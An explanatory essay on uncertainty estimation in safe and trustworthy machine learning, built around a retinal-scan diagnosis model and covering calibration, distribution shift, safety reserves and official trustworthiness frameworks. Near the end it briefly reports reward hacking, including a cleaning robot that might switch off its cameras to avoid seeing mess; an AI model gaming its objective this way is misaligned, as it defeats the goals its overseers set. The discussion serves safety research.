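# Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning and the Role of Uncertainty Estimation

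## What does it mean for a model to be uncertain?

In machine learning, a computer program learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. The resulting model takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as a diagnosis. It does this for every input, including those it handles badly. Uncertainty estimation, which many researchers call "uncertainty quantification", means computing, along with each prediction, a measure of how wrong it may be.

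That measure is useful to researchers in two overlapping fields. Those who work on safe machine learning try to prevent serious harm from learned models, and those who work on trustworthy machine learning try to ensure that reliance on them is justified. Both groups worry most about critical systems, whose failure can kill, injure or cause other severe loss. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out that people might not question a wrong answer that comes with 95% confidence, whereas a report of high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts.

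Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain model uncertainty using the example of a model that reads eye scans for disease. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, trained such a model on 14,884 three-dimensional scans of the retina. It chose the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 test patients, while the two best of eight human experts, working from the same scans alone, erred on 6.7% and 6.8%. A model like this is a critical system when a clinic relies on it, because some of the conditions it could miss destroy sight quickly.

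Developers of a critical system normally state the conditions under which it should work. This statement is called the operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving. For the eye-scan model, the ODD might be photographs of adults with diabetes, taken with either of two named camera types and sharp enough to show the small blood vessels.

### How a model learns, and what its scores are

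Supervised learning starts from examples with known answers. Here each example pairs a scan xᵢ with an expert's label yᵢ, "diseased" or "healthy". The model f contains adjustable numbers, often millions of them. A loss function ℓ turns the model's output and the correct label into a penalty, and training adjusts the numbers to make the average penalty over all N examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

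This procedure needs graded outputs. A yes or no would stay the same under most small adjustments, so it wouldn't show which adjustments improve the model. The model therefore gives each possible answer a score, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the score of the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. A final step called softmax makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1, so the output looks like probabilities, such as 0.8 for diseased and 0.2 for healthy.

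There is a decent argument that a model's scores ought to be probabilities. Suppose that 80% of all scans with a certain appearance come from diseased eyes. If a model gives them all the disease score p, its average loss is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest at exactly p = 0.8. The loss there is 0.50, compared with 0.93 at p = 0.99. But this argument concerns the average over all possible scans, and training uses a finite set in which every label is 0 or 1. A large network can fit those labels almost perfectly, and it can then reduce the loss further only by pushing its scores towards 0 and 1. On new scans it still gives extreme scores but makes more errors. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, names these 0-or-1 labels as one reason why models end up overconfident.

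Predictions with higher confidence scores tend to be wrong less often, but a score of 99.9% does not mean that one such prediction in a thousand will be wrong. So Rudner and Toner probably go too far when they see no particular reason to think a score of 99.9% is more reliable than one of 95%.

They point to a second problem, which more careful training would not fix. The scores must add up to 1 over the available answers, so the model has no way to express "none of the above". If the eye-scan model is given a photograph of a hand, it will still divide its score between "diseased" and "healthy". Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) note in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* that with two answers, the higher score can never drop below 0.5. Adding a third answer for everything else does not help much, because nobody has a training set that represents everything else.

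### Blurred scans and unfamiliar cameras

Suppose a patient moved, and the photograph is too blurred to show the tiny bulges in the blood vessels that mark early diabetic eye disease. Some photographs blurred in this way come from diseased eyes and some from healthy ones. Collecting more of them would give a more exact proportion but would not show whether this patient has the disease. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or chance in the data and which more data of the same kind would not remove. It is common in practice. *CalibCause* (2026), a study of automated grading of diabetic eye disease, notes that photographs from routine screening are often blurred or badly lit. De Fauw and colleagues found regions in their scans where nobody could tell the type of tissue from the image. Disagreement between the experts who label the data also counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

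Now suppose the scan is sharp but comes from a type of scanner that never appeared in training. An ophthalmologist may see the disease at once, but the model has not learned from such scans. Its uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could in principle reduce it. Here, labelled scans from the new scanner could supply the missing knowledge. De Fauw and colleagues designed their system around this problem. One network turns the raw scan into a map of tissues and a second makes a diagnosis from the map, so only the first needs retraining for a new type of scanner.

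The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the two examples suggest. A sharper photograph would settle the blurred case, but it would be a different input and so not "more data of the same kind". Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on the type of model and which patient features it receives. Researchers disagree about whether any method can reliably separate the two.

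A single set of scores cannot show which kind of uncertainty a model has. The simplest measures of uncertainty use only these scores. One is 1 minus the highest score, and another is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which for two answers ranges from 0 bits, when one answer has the whole score, to 1 bit, when each has 0.5. If the blurred scan and the scan from the new camera both score 0.5, both have an entropy of 1 bit, even though the first needs a new photograph and the second needs a new training set. The second scan might also score 0.97, in which case neither measure would flag it. Methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore use additional information, such as how much several models disagree.

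### When the data change

The new camera is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. "Distribution" here means which scans a source produces, how often, and with which diagnoses. Several of these can change at once. Poyrazer and colleagues trained models on 3,662 photographs taken with several cameras at an Indian hospital and tested them on 1,744 taken with one camera at a French hospital. The images looked different, and 40.6% of the Indian photographs showed disease serious enough for referral, compared with 26.2% of the French ones. The meaning of a label can also change, which Valdenegro-Toro calls concept shift. *CalibCause* traced part of a large drop in performance at an unfamiliar site to a change in the boundaries between disease grades, and a small local sample was enough to correct that part.

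A routine software update can cause a shift. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a regional programme in the UK that used a model to decide which women to call back after a breast scan. At the vendor's preset threshold, the recall rate was 48.3%. Local recalibration lowered it to 13.0%. The rate then rose roughly threefold when the software on the mammography machines changed, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each version.

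Shift describes a whole stream of data. A single input unlike those the model was trained to handle is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Software can catch a photograph of a dog fairly easily, because it is far from anything in the eye-scan training set. A retinal image from an unfamiliar camera is much closer to the training images and much harder to catch.

The abbreviations OOD (out of distribution) and ODD (operational design domain) are easy to confuse. People specify the operational design domain in terms such as camera type and patient group, whereas whether an input is out of distribution depends only on the training data. A photograph of a rare tumour taken with an approved camera is inside the operational design domain but may resemble nothing in the training set.

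### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and observed frequency. If the eye-scan model gives 200 scans a disease score of 80%, then 160 of them should come from diseased eyes. If only 120 do, the scores are overconfident, and if 190 do, they are underconfident. Checking calibration requires a large group of patients with known outcomes, because a single patient either has the disease or does not.

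Doctors need calibrated probabilities because they base decisions on them. Rudner and Toner compare a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease to one with a 30% chance. Neither patient probably has the disease, but a doctor would be unlikely to treat them the same way. If a clinic refers everyone who scores above 30%, and the scores are twice the true frequency, it will refer patients whose real chance is as low as 15%. These referrals can be wrong even when the model ranks patients by risk very well. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* raises the same danger.

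The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It works with confidence in the chosen answer, so a disease score of 10% counts as 90% confidence in "healthy". The evaluator sorts the N predictions into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the cases:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, accₘ the fraction of them that the model got right, and confₘ their average confidence. For example, 1,000 scans might fall into two bins: 600 with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and 400 with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy.

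ECE = (600/1000) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (400/1000) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06

On average, the stated confidence is off by six percentage points. All of the error comes from the first bin, where 120 answers are wrong instead of the 60 expected at 90% confidence. Valdenegro-Toro suggests the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where a large local error matters more than the average. Here it is 0.10.

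Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose 300 cases have 85% confidence and 95% accuracy, and another 300 have 95% confidence and 85% accuracy. In one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 90%, so the bin would add nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins would separate the two groups and reveal the errors, but each bin would hold fewer cases, so its measured accuracy would be noisier.

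### Calibrated and still useless

If 10% of a population has a disease, a model that outputs "10%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of the people it scores at 10% have the disease. It is also 90% accurate if it predicts "healthy" for every score below 50%. However, it gives sick and healthy patients the same score, so it cannot tell them apart and would miss every case.

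The constant model cannot rank patients. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly picked diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly picked healthy one, with ties counting half. The constant model gets 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC does not measure calibration. Squaring every disease score, so that 0.8 becomes 0.64, ruins the calibration but leaves the order of the patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

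Uncertainty estimation calls for a different ranking, with wrong answers given lower confidence than right ones. Suppose two models each read 1,000 scans and get 900 right. Model A has 90% confidence in every answer. Model B has 99% confidence in 800 answers, of which 792 are right, and 54% confidence in the other 200, of which 108 are right. Both models have an ECE of zero. If a specialist re-reads model B's 200 least confident cases, 8 errors are left among the other 800. Model A's confidence is the same for every case, so the 200 have to be picked at random, which leaves about 80 errors. AUROC can measure this ranking too, with right and wrong answers in place of healthy and diseased patients. It is 0.5 for A and 0.90 for B.

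On real scans, models often have one of these properties without another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 242,000 retinal photographs and tested models on three diseases. The table gives their results for one general-purpose image network. For the last column, they removed the least confident answers step by step, measured the error rate among the remaining answers at each step, and averaged those rates.

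| Disease | Ranking of patients (AUROC, higher is better) | Calibration error (ECE, lower is better) | Error among retained answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 0.911 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Glaucoma | 0.908 | 0.171 | 0.078 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.792 | 0.045 | 0.167 |

The model for diabetic retinopathy has by far the best calibration but the worst figures in the other two columns. The model for macular degeneration ranks patients best but has the worst calibration. Part of that error may come from the training recipe, which gave extra weight to the rarer class and so could push disease scores above the true frequency. The last column also needs care, because it improves when a model makes fewer mistakes overall, not only when it sorts them better.

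Poyrazer and colleagues' results on French photographs show how a good ECE can mislead. One of their three models used RETFound, a network pretrained on about 1.6 million retinal images. Between the Indian and the French data, its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.697 and its ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.086. That was still the lowest ECE of the three on the French images. Another model, built on MedSigLIP, a network pretrained on medical images with text, had a worse ECE of 0.109 but a far better AUROC of 0.915. They suggest that RETFound's scores had bunched up near 0.5, where confidence is low and a small gap between confidence and accuracy is easy to achieve. (They trained only a small final part of each model; RETFound had reached an AUROC of 0.822 on the same French images in earlier work that retrained it more fully.) The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability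 and the outcome, penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking. MedSigLIP had the better Brier score, 0.127 compared with 0.185 for RETFound (lower is better).

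## What does safe machine learning aim at, and where does uncertainty come in?

Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score don't account for how much harm a mistake does. If the eye-scan model refers a healthy patient, the patient loses an afternoon at a clinic, but if it misses a disease that destroys sight quickly, the patient may go blind. Researchers in safe machine learning start from this difference in harm. They also need a definition of "safe" that applies across industries. The textbook chapter *Safety*, published by Manning, gives toys without lead paint and roads without tight bends as examples of industry-specific rules, which don't help someone building a model to approve loans.

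### A definition from engineering

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), by Varshney at IBM Research, defined safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), by Varshney and Alemzadeh, then applied the definition to physical machines such as self-driving cars, decisions about people, and online products.

A harm, in this definition, is an unwanted outcome whose cost exceeds some threshold. A bad film recommendation is unwanted but not unsafe. Risk is the expected cost of harm, which engineers can compute when they know the probabilities. Suppose the eye-scan model misses a blinding disease in 1 of every 1,000 patients, and society puts the cost of a miss at $200,000. The risk is $200 per patient. If the clinic bought a new camera, it would introduce epistemic uncertainty, because the miss rate might change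 and engineers couldn't compute the risk until they had tested the model on the new photographs.

The definition goes back to the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who studied how engineers make things safe. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) contrasts a roulette bet, where the gambler knows the odds, with a choice between two dinner parties, where the odds are unknown. Hansson thinks nearly all real decisions, including those in engineering, resemble the second choice. For example, when cars got better brakes, drivers drove faster or braked later, and no designer could have put a meaningful probability on that beforehand.

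The argument for the definition, and for applying it to machine learning, has six steps:

1. Safety means preventing harms, however much or little anyone knows about their probabilities.
2. Engineers know the probabilities of some harms and can reduce the risk from them by calculation.
3. Other harms arise in rare or unforeseen conditions, where nobody knows the probabilities.
4. An engineer who reduces only the calculated risk does nothing about those harms.
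5. The standard way to train a model reduces only an estimate of risk.
6. Standard training is therefore not enough to make a model safe.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute, since a small enough calculated risk might seem acceptable. Hansson defends it with the example of an imaginary ship. A risk analysis finds that the ship will almost certainly never sink, and that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. The money would save far more people if spent elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result could be disastrous. He doubts that any calculation can correct for the chance that it is itself wrong.

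Some definitions of safety leave out uncertainty. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) follows an international standard under which a system is safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. Risk here depends on how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, had already objected to defining safety as the inverse of risk, because every actual risk figure is an estimate based on incomplete knowledge.

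In practice, engineers may do similar work under either definition. To show that a risk is below the tolerable level, they need evidence good enough to rule out a risk above that level, so they still have to account for uncertainty. The tolerable-risk definition has the advantage of setting a point at which they can stop, whereas the goal of reducing risk and uncertainty has no end point.

### What a low average loss leaves out

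With enough examples, the average loss that training minimises approaches the expected loss over all the cases the model could be given. This mathematical result depends on assumptions, and Varshney gives three reasons why it does not address epistemic uncertainty.

One is that the training examples may come from the wrong distribution. Developers can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to the examples that will be more common in use. If patients over 70 make up 10% of the training set and 30% of a clinic's patients, each of their scans counts three times as much. But this requires knowing the new distribution, which Varshney points out is sometimes impossible. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) add in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the weights become very unstable when the old and new distributions are far apart. They also note that the method assumes a given image should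 be labeled the same way in both distributions. Nobody can check this without labels from the new one, so the method can fail without anyone noticing.

Sparse regions are a problem even when the training data come from the right distribution. Suppose 1 patient in 20,000 has diabetic eye disease together with a rare inherited disorder. A training set of 15,000 scans would probably contain one such patient or none. The model will still give an answer for these patients, but the answer comes from its inductive bias, the assumptions built into that type of model about how to extend a pattern beyond the data. Getting all of these patients wrong would raise the error rate by only 0.005 percentage points, so the average loss gives developers hardly any reason to care.

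Varshney's remaining reason is that a model is used on a limited number of cases, while the expected loss describes the long run. If a model errs on 1% of patients and a small clinic sees 20 patients, there is an 18% chance of at least one error, which would make the clinic's error rate 5% or more. Varshney concludes that for a handful of patients the maximum error matters more than the average.

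This last reason seems weaker than the other two. If the clinic knows that the error rate is 1% for every patient, the 18% is ordinary chance and counts as risk under Varshney's own definition. The uncertainty is epistemic only if error rates differ between kinds of patient and the clinic cannot tell which kinds it will see.

Varshney also criticizes the loss function, which usually measures the gap between prediction and label and leaves out the harm to people. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Varshney gave the example of a spam filter. A typical loss function gives the same penalty for hiding an urgent email sent by the user's boss as for hiding a trivial one.

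These problems don't affect all applications equally. In medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, mistakes can do severe harm and the training data may not represent the people concerned. By contrast, Varshney thinks minimising the average loss is enough for uses such as video compression and the ranking of news stories, where a company can learn from billions of clicks and a mistake does little harm. News ranking looks like a doubtful example, because measuring harm click by click would miss any harm that comes from what a whole population reads.

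### Four strategies, and which of them need an uncertainty estimate

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorts them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney identified machine-learning techniques that fit each category. Only safe fail always needs an uncertainty estimate for each prediction.

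Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, filling an airship with helium is safer than filling it with hydrogen and trying to keep sparks away. In machine learning, the hazard is a pattern that holds in the training data by accident and fails elsewhere. Suppose most of the diseased eyes in a training set came from one hospital, whose camera leaves a black border around the image. A complex network may learn to treat the border as a sign of disease. Developers can avoid this by using a model simple enough to read, so that they notice it relies on the border and remove the border, or by allowing only features with a causal link to the disease.

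Neither approach needs an uncertainty estimate. Varshney accepts that they may reduce accuracy on familiar data. A bigger difficulty is that people must be able to interpret the model, and the National Academies consider it impossible to inspect a large network's internals and find the gaps in what it has learned.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the model, such as audits, operator training, posted warnings, and software that helps people set up a model properly. Varshney also includes publishing code and data, which lets outsiders look for hazards. They need both because a model's behaviour depends as much on its training data as on its code. Most of these safeguards work without uncertainty estimates, but an on-screen warning that a particular diagnosis is doubtful relies on one and can only be as good as that estimate.

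A system with safe fail stays safe when it cannot do its job. For example, a dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep. The equivalent in machine learning is abstention, in which the model withholds its prediction and a person takes over. The usual trigger is low confidence, which means the case is close to the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another, such as from "healthy" to "diseased".

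Varshney argues that this trigger works only where training examples are plentiful and cases near the boundary are ambiguous, like the blurred scans. Where there are no examples, inductive bias alone fixes the position of the boundary, so a strange case can be far from it and get a high score for no good reason. Varshney advises sending every rare combination of features to a person, whatever the score. A safe-fail mechanism therefore needs to detect unfamiliar inputs as well as ambiguous ones. It also needs a fallback that works in the time available because, as Amodei and colleagues note, there may be no time to ask anyone in urgent situations.

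### How a safety reserve works

A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load engineers expect. Hansson lists five dangers that such factors guard against: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, errors in the theory, unknown ways of failing, and human mistakes. Statistics can describe how loads and materials vary, at least in theory. But two curves may fit the same strength measurements equally well and still give very different probabilities of very weak specimens, the ones that matter. The other three dangers can't be given sensible probabilities.

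Varshney's version for machine learning gives up some average performance in return for protection against unknown conditions. Let θ stand for whatever the developer does not know, such as the conditions in which people will use the model. R(h, θ) is the error rate of model h under θ, and R\*(θ) is the lowest error rate that any model could reach if the developer knew θ. The developer then chooses the model h that minimises

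max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)]

This is a safety margin because it is a difference. Dividing by R\*(θ) instead of subtracting it would give a safety factor. The table applies the formula to two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in familiar conditions | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Error in unfamiliar conditions | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Average error if 5% of cases are unfamiliar | 1.95% | 2.10% | 1.10% |
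| Largest excess over best achievable | 17 points | 1 point | 0 points |

Model A has the lower average error, since 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. Its error in unfamiliar conditions is 17 points above the best achievable, while model B's error is never more than 1 point above it, so B is better on safety margin. B is also better on safety factor, since its error is at most twice the best achievable, compared with almost 7 times for A.

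If the 5% estimate is right, A makes 195 errors over 10,000 cases and B makes 210, so the reserve adds 15 errors. If 20% of the cases are unfamiliar, A makes 480 errors and B makes 240. The two models make the same number of errors when the unfamiliar share is 1/17, or about 5.9%. A developer who chose A for its lower average error would therefore have chosen the worse model if the true share were 6% instead of 5%.

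Choosing the model with the lowest worst-case error, without subtracting the best achievable error, can favor the wrong model. Suppose some scans are so blurred that no model could get below 40% error, and that A errs on 41% of them and B on 42%. A now has the lower worst-case error, but only because of scans on which neither model is useful. Subtracting the best achievable error leaves an excess of 1 point for A and 2 points for B on these scans. A's largest excess is still its 17 points on unfamiliar scans, so B is still the better choice.

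Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe a related family of methods, distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the largest expected loss over a chosen set of distributions. The basic form does not subtract the best achievable loss, so distributions on which even the best model has a high loss can dominate the objective in this way.

A safety reserve requires a judgement about which conditions are possible, but not an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. The result can depend heavily on that judgement. When the unfamiliar share is p, A's average error exceeds the best achievable by 17p points, while B's exceeds it by 1 point whatever p is. If the developer could guarantee that p stays at or below 5%, A's excess would be at most 0.85 points, which is less than B's, so A would be the choice under the same rule.

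Extra steel protects a bridge against almost any cause of overload, including causes nobody has thought of, but a model that copes well with new cameras may have no protection against a new disease. The developer has to name in advance the conditions the model must handle, and needs data from those conditions to know that the best achievable error is 3%.

### Objections to the definition

Bayesian statisticians treat probability as a degree of belief, so they can put a probability on anything, including whether a calculation is wrong. For many of them, there is therefore no separate category of unknown probabilities, and safety just means low risk. Varshney acknowledged this view in the Carnegie Council talk but did not argue against it.

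One reply is that the distinction remains useful even to a Bayesian. Suppose a doctor is sure that one model errs on 10% of scans from a new camera, and thinks that a second errs on either 0% or 20%, with equal probability. For the doctor, the chance of an error on the next scan is 10% with either model. Over 100 scans, the first model will probably make between 4 and 16 errors, while the second will make either none or about 20. Testing the second model on 50 labelled scans would almost certainly reveal its error rate, because a model that errs 20% of the time gets 50 scans in a row right only about once in 70,000 attempts. The doctor would learn nothing new about the first model's error rate from the same test. A Bayesian can express this difference as a spread of belief over error rates, and whether to call that spread "uncertainty" is mostly a question of terminology.

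There is more disagreement about where the numbers come from. Suppose the risk analysis for Hansson's ship puts the chance of sinking at one in a billion. An engineer who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong, and a 1 in 100 chance of sinking if it is, should put the overall chance at about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and it would cut the cost of the lifeboats from $1,000 million per life saved to about $100,000. So a Bayesian who takes the possibility of error seriously would also fit the lifeboats. Hansson would worry that this result depends on the engineer's two guesses.

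Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, recommend using both. They find probabilistic analysis good for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but would keep safety factors for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

Another objection is that estimating uncertainty does not reduce it. Reporting 55% confidence in a diagnosis adds no information about the patient. Hansson raises a similar point about his own account, that reducing uncertainty is strictly a goal of knowledge and not a practical one. He answers that better knowledge leads to better decisions, and that an option with little uncertainty keeps the possible danger within narrower limits.

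Uncertainty estimates work similarly. In the earlier example, having a specialist re-read model B's least confident scans cut uncaught errors from 100 to 8, assuming the specialist was right. The model's epistemic uncertainty was unchanged, but far fewer of its mistakes reached patients. Estimates can also show developers which data to collect next, and collecting that data does reduce epistemic uncertainty. If nobody acts on the estimates, though, the objection is correct and they add nothing to safety.

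Another weakness is that the definition gives two quantities to reduce but no way to trade one against the other. Suppose an old model made 1,500 errors on 100,000 test scans, so its error rate is almost certainly between 1.4% and 1.6%. A new model made 1 error on 100 scans. Its estimated error rate is lower, at 1%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.03% to 5.4%. The definition does not determine which model is safer. One very cautious way to make the trade is to compare the worst plausible rates, which would favour the old model. It would be better to test the new model on a few thousand more scans.

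The most serious objection is that a model can have very little uncertainty and still do harm because it has the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and may learn to switch off its own cameras. More data would not help, because the robot already predicts correctly that it will see no mess, and measuring its uncertainty would not reveal the problem.

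The eye-scan model could fail in a similar but milder way. If all the experts who label its training scans overlook an early sign of disease, the model can be confident and perfectly calibrated against their labels but still wrong about the patients.

Amodei and colleagues suggest making the agent uncertain about the objective itself. It would consider many possible reward functions, with a prior belief that random changes to its surroundings are more likely to be bad than good, which would give it a reason to avoid large side effects. The difficulty is choosing the baseline from which to measure change. Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may hurt someone. Varshney would have developers encode society's values in the loss function and calls this problem the crux for self-driving cars and surgical robots, but this proposal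 describes the difficulty more than it solves it.

The definition still holds despite this objection. Society decides what counts as a harm, so a robot that breaks things is unsafe however certain it is. But the objection does show that uncertainty estimates on a model's predictions cannot be enough for safety, because they don't measure whether the model is predicting or pursuing the right thing.

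### Where later agendas put uncertainty

Researchers have written several agendas for safe machine learning since 2016, and uncertainty estimation plays a different role in each. Amodei and colleagues listed five problems. Harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing the intended task, both come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight means supervising a system when checking every action is impractical. The last two are safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without disasters, and robustness to distributional shift.

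"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses uncertainty mainly as part of the problem of shift, where a model meets data unlike its training data. The goals are that the model often performs well on the new data and that people can tell when it performs badly. Some of the paper's authors had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and seen them make confident mistakes on noisy ones. As a challenge, they proposed building a recogniser that stays calibrated on noisy and accented speech without getting worse on the original test. Uncertainty has a smaller part in the paper's other problems. For example, an agent that can estimate how unsure it is about the result of an action could avoid actions with a small chance of catastrophe.

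In 2018, safety researchers at DeepMind divided the field into specification (defining what a system should do), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). They listed uncertainty estimates under robustness, next to safety margins.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values) and systemic safety (using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks). It places coping with rare events, such as a stop sign printed on a shirt, under robustness, and places calibration and the detection of unusual inputs under monitoring. This puts the two goals that Amodei and colleagues had set for distribution shift in different areas.

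The move reflects Hendrycks and colleagues' view that the estimates are for human operators, who have to know when to trust a model and when to override it, and who may defer to it too much if they cannot tell. They compare such operators with the staff of nuclear power plants and air traffic control. A detector that raises too many false alarms is of little use because operators get tired of them, and standard calibration measures do not cover this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider calibration harder on data unlike the training set than on ordinary test data.

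The National Academies returned to the question in 2025 from a safety engineering perspective. They name five properties that make learned models hard to use in critical systems, two of which concern uncertainty. First, predictions are always approximate, so decisions based on them need a measure of how approximate the predictions are. Second, models have difficulty recognising inputs that their training data did not cover. A self-driving car that can detect something unfamiliar could slow down and leave more space around it.

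Their comparison with existing practice helps explain why they treat this as urgent. An error rate of 5% is excellent on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, while standards for critical software allow for subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is so large that the committee does not expect better training alone to close it. It expects engineers to design systems that can make decisions despite substantial uncertainty about what their sensors show. The National Academies also want researchers to stop focusing on algorithms' performance in isolation.

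The word "safety" has since acquired more meanings. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes safety as no less important for chatbots and treatment recommendations than for robots, but less well defined and more dependent on context. Liu and colleagues include security, fairness, trustworthiness and even wider access to AI research, though wider access has little to do with a definition based on severe harm. They treat trustworthiness as part of safety, while the textbook chapter *Safety* treats safety as one requirement for a trustworthy system.

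## What does trustworthy machine learning aim at, and which aims does uncertainty estimation serve?

Trust is an attitude, such as a doctor's willingness to act on the eye-scan model's answers. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, and of the people who build and run it, that would justify this trust. Doctors can trust the model too little, for example by ignoring it at a clinic where it does well, or too much, by continuing to accept every answer after the clinic buys a new camera and the error rate triples.

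Trusting a system too much is usually more dangerous than trusting it too little, and it may be common. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings and often see these systems as more objective than humans.

Researchers in trustworthy machine learning therefore aim to make systems trustworthy and hope that trust follows. Levene and Wooldridge, in *Uncertainty quantification in trustworthy AI*, a blog post from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, argue that telling users about uncertainty makes a system more transparent and so increases their trust in it. But a good estimate should sometimes lower trust. For example, a warning of high uncertainty should lead the doctor with the new camera to rely on the model less. If users in a survey trust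 a system more once it shows a confidence score, that is not evidence that the system is trustworthy.

### Two official lists

Two public bodies have published widely used lists of what makes AI trustworthy. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out seven requirements. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, settled them after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US framework, lists seven characteristics. The table roughly matches the items in the two lists.

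| EU expert group (2019) | Closest match in NIST's list (2023) |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No separate heading |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
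| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate heading |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, since nobody should rely on a model that is usually wrong, however private or transparent it is. The agency also expects the characteristics to conflict. For example, a developer may have to give up some accuracy to make a model interpretable. NIST leaves such choices to the people responsible for each use and asks them to choose openly.

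Uncertainty appears in the details, though neither list has it as a heading. After its guidelines, the EU group published a self-assessment checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). One question under technical robustness and safety is whether developers have a proper procedure for handling results with a low confidence score. Another, under transparency, is whether they tell users about limitations such as error rates. An error rate describes the system as a whole, so a developer could answer yes to the transparency question without reporting how uncertain any single prediction is.

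The US framework mentions "measures of uncertainty" in connection with testing, where the phrase refers to the precision of test results, not the uncertainty of individual predictions. NIST addresses individual predictions less directly, by recommending that organisations document a system's "knowledge limits" and show that it can fail safely when operated beyond them. A learned model probably can't do that without an estimate of epistemic uncertainty or some other check that an input is familiar.

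NIST is now revising the framework and preparing a version for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, give examples of what this version might cover, including a plant monitor that operators watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity" and a system that alerts its human supervisors as its performance degrades. They do not mention uncertainty estimation, though both examples need something close to it.

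### Accounts that put uncertainty at the centre

Some researchers give uncertainty a much bigger role. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) covers it as one of four topics, along with explainability, evaluation, and generalisation to data unlike the training set. In its example, a self-driving car on a winding road along a cliff should detect that its surroundings are unusual and prompt the driver to take over.

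Levene and Wooldridge call the role of uncertainty "important, but often overlooked". They work in metrology, the science of measurement, where a result reported without its uncertainty counts as incomplete. In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022), Sicking, Akila and colleagues call uncertainty estimation a cornerstone of "trustworthy (safe) machine learning".

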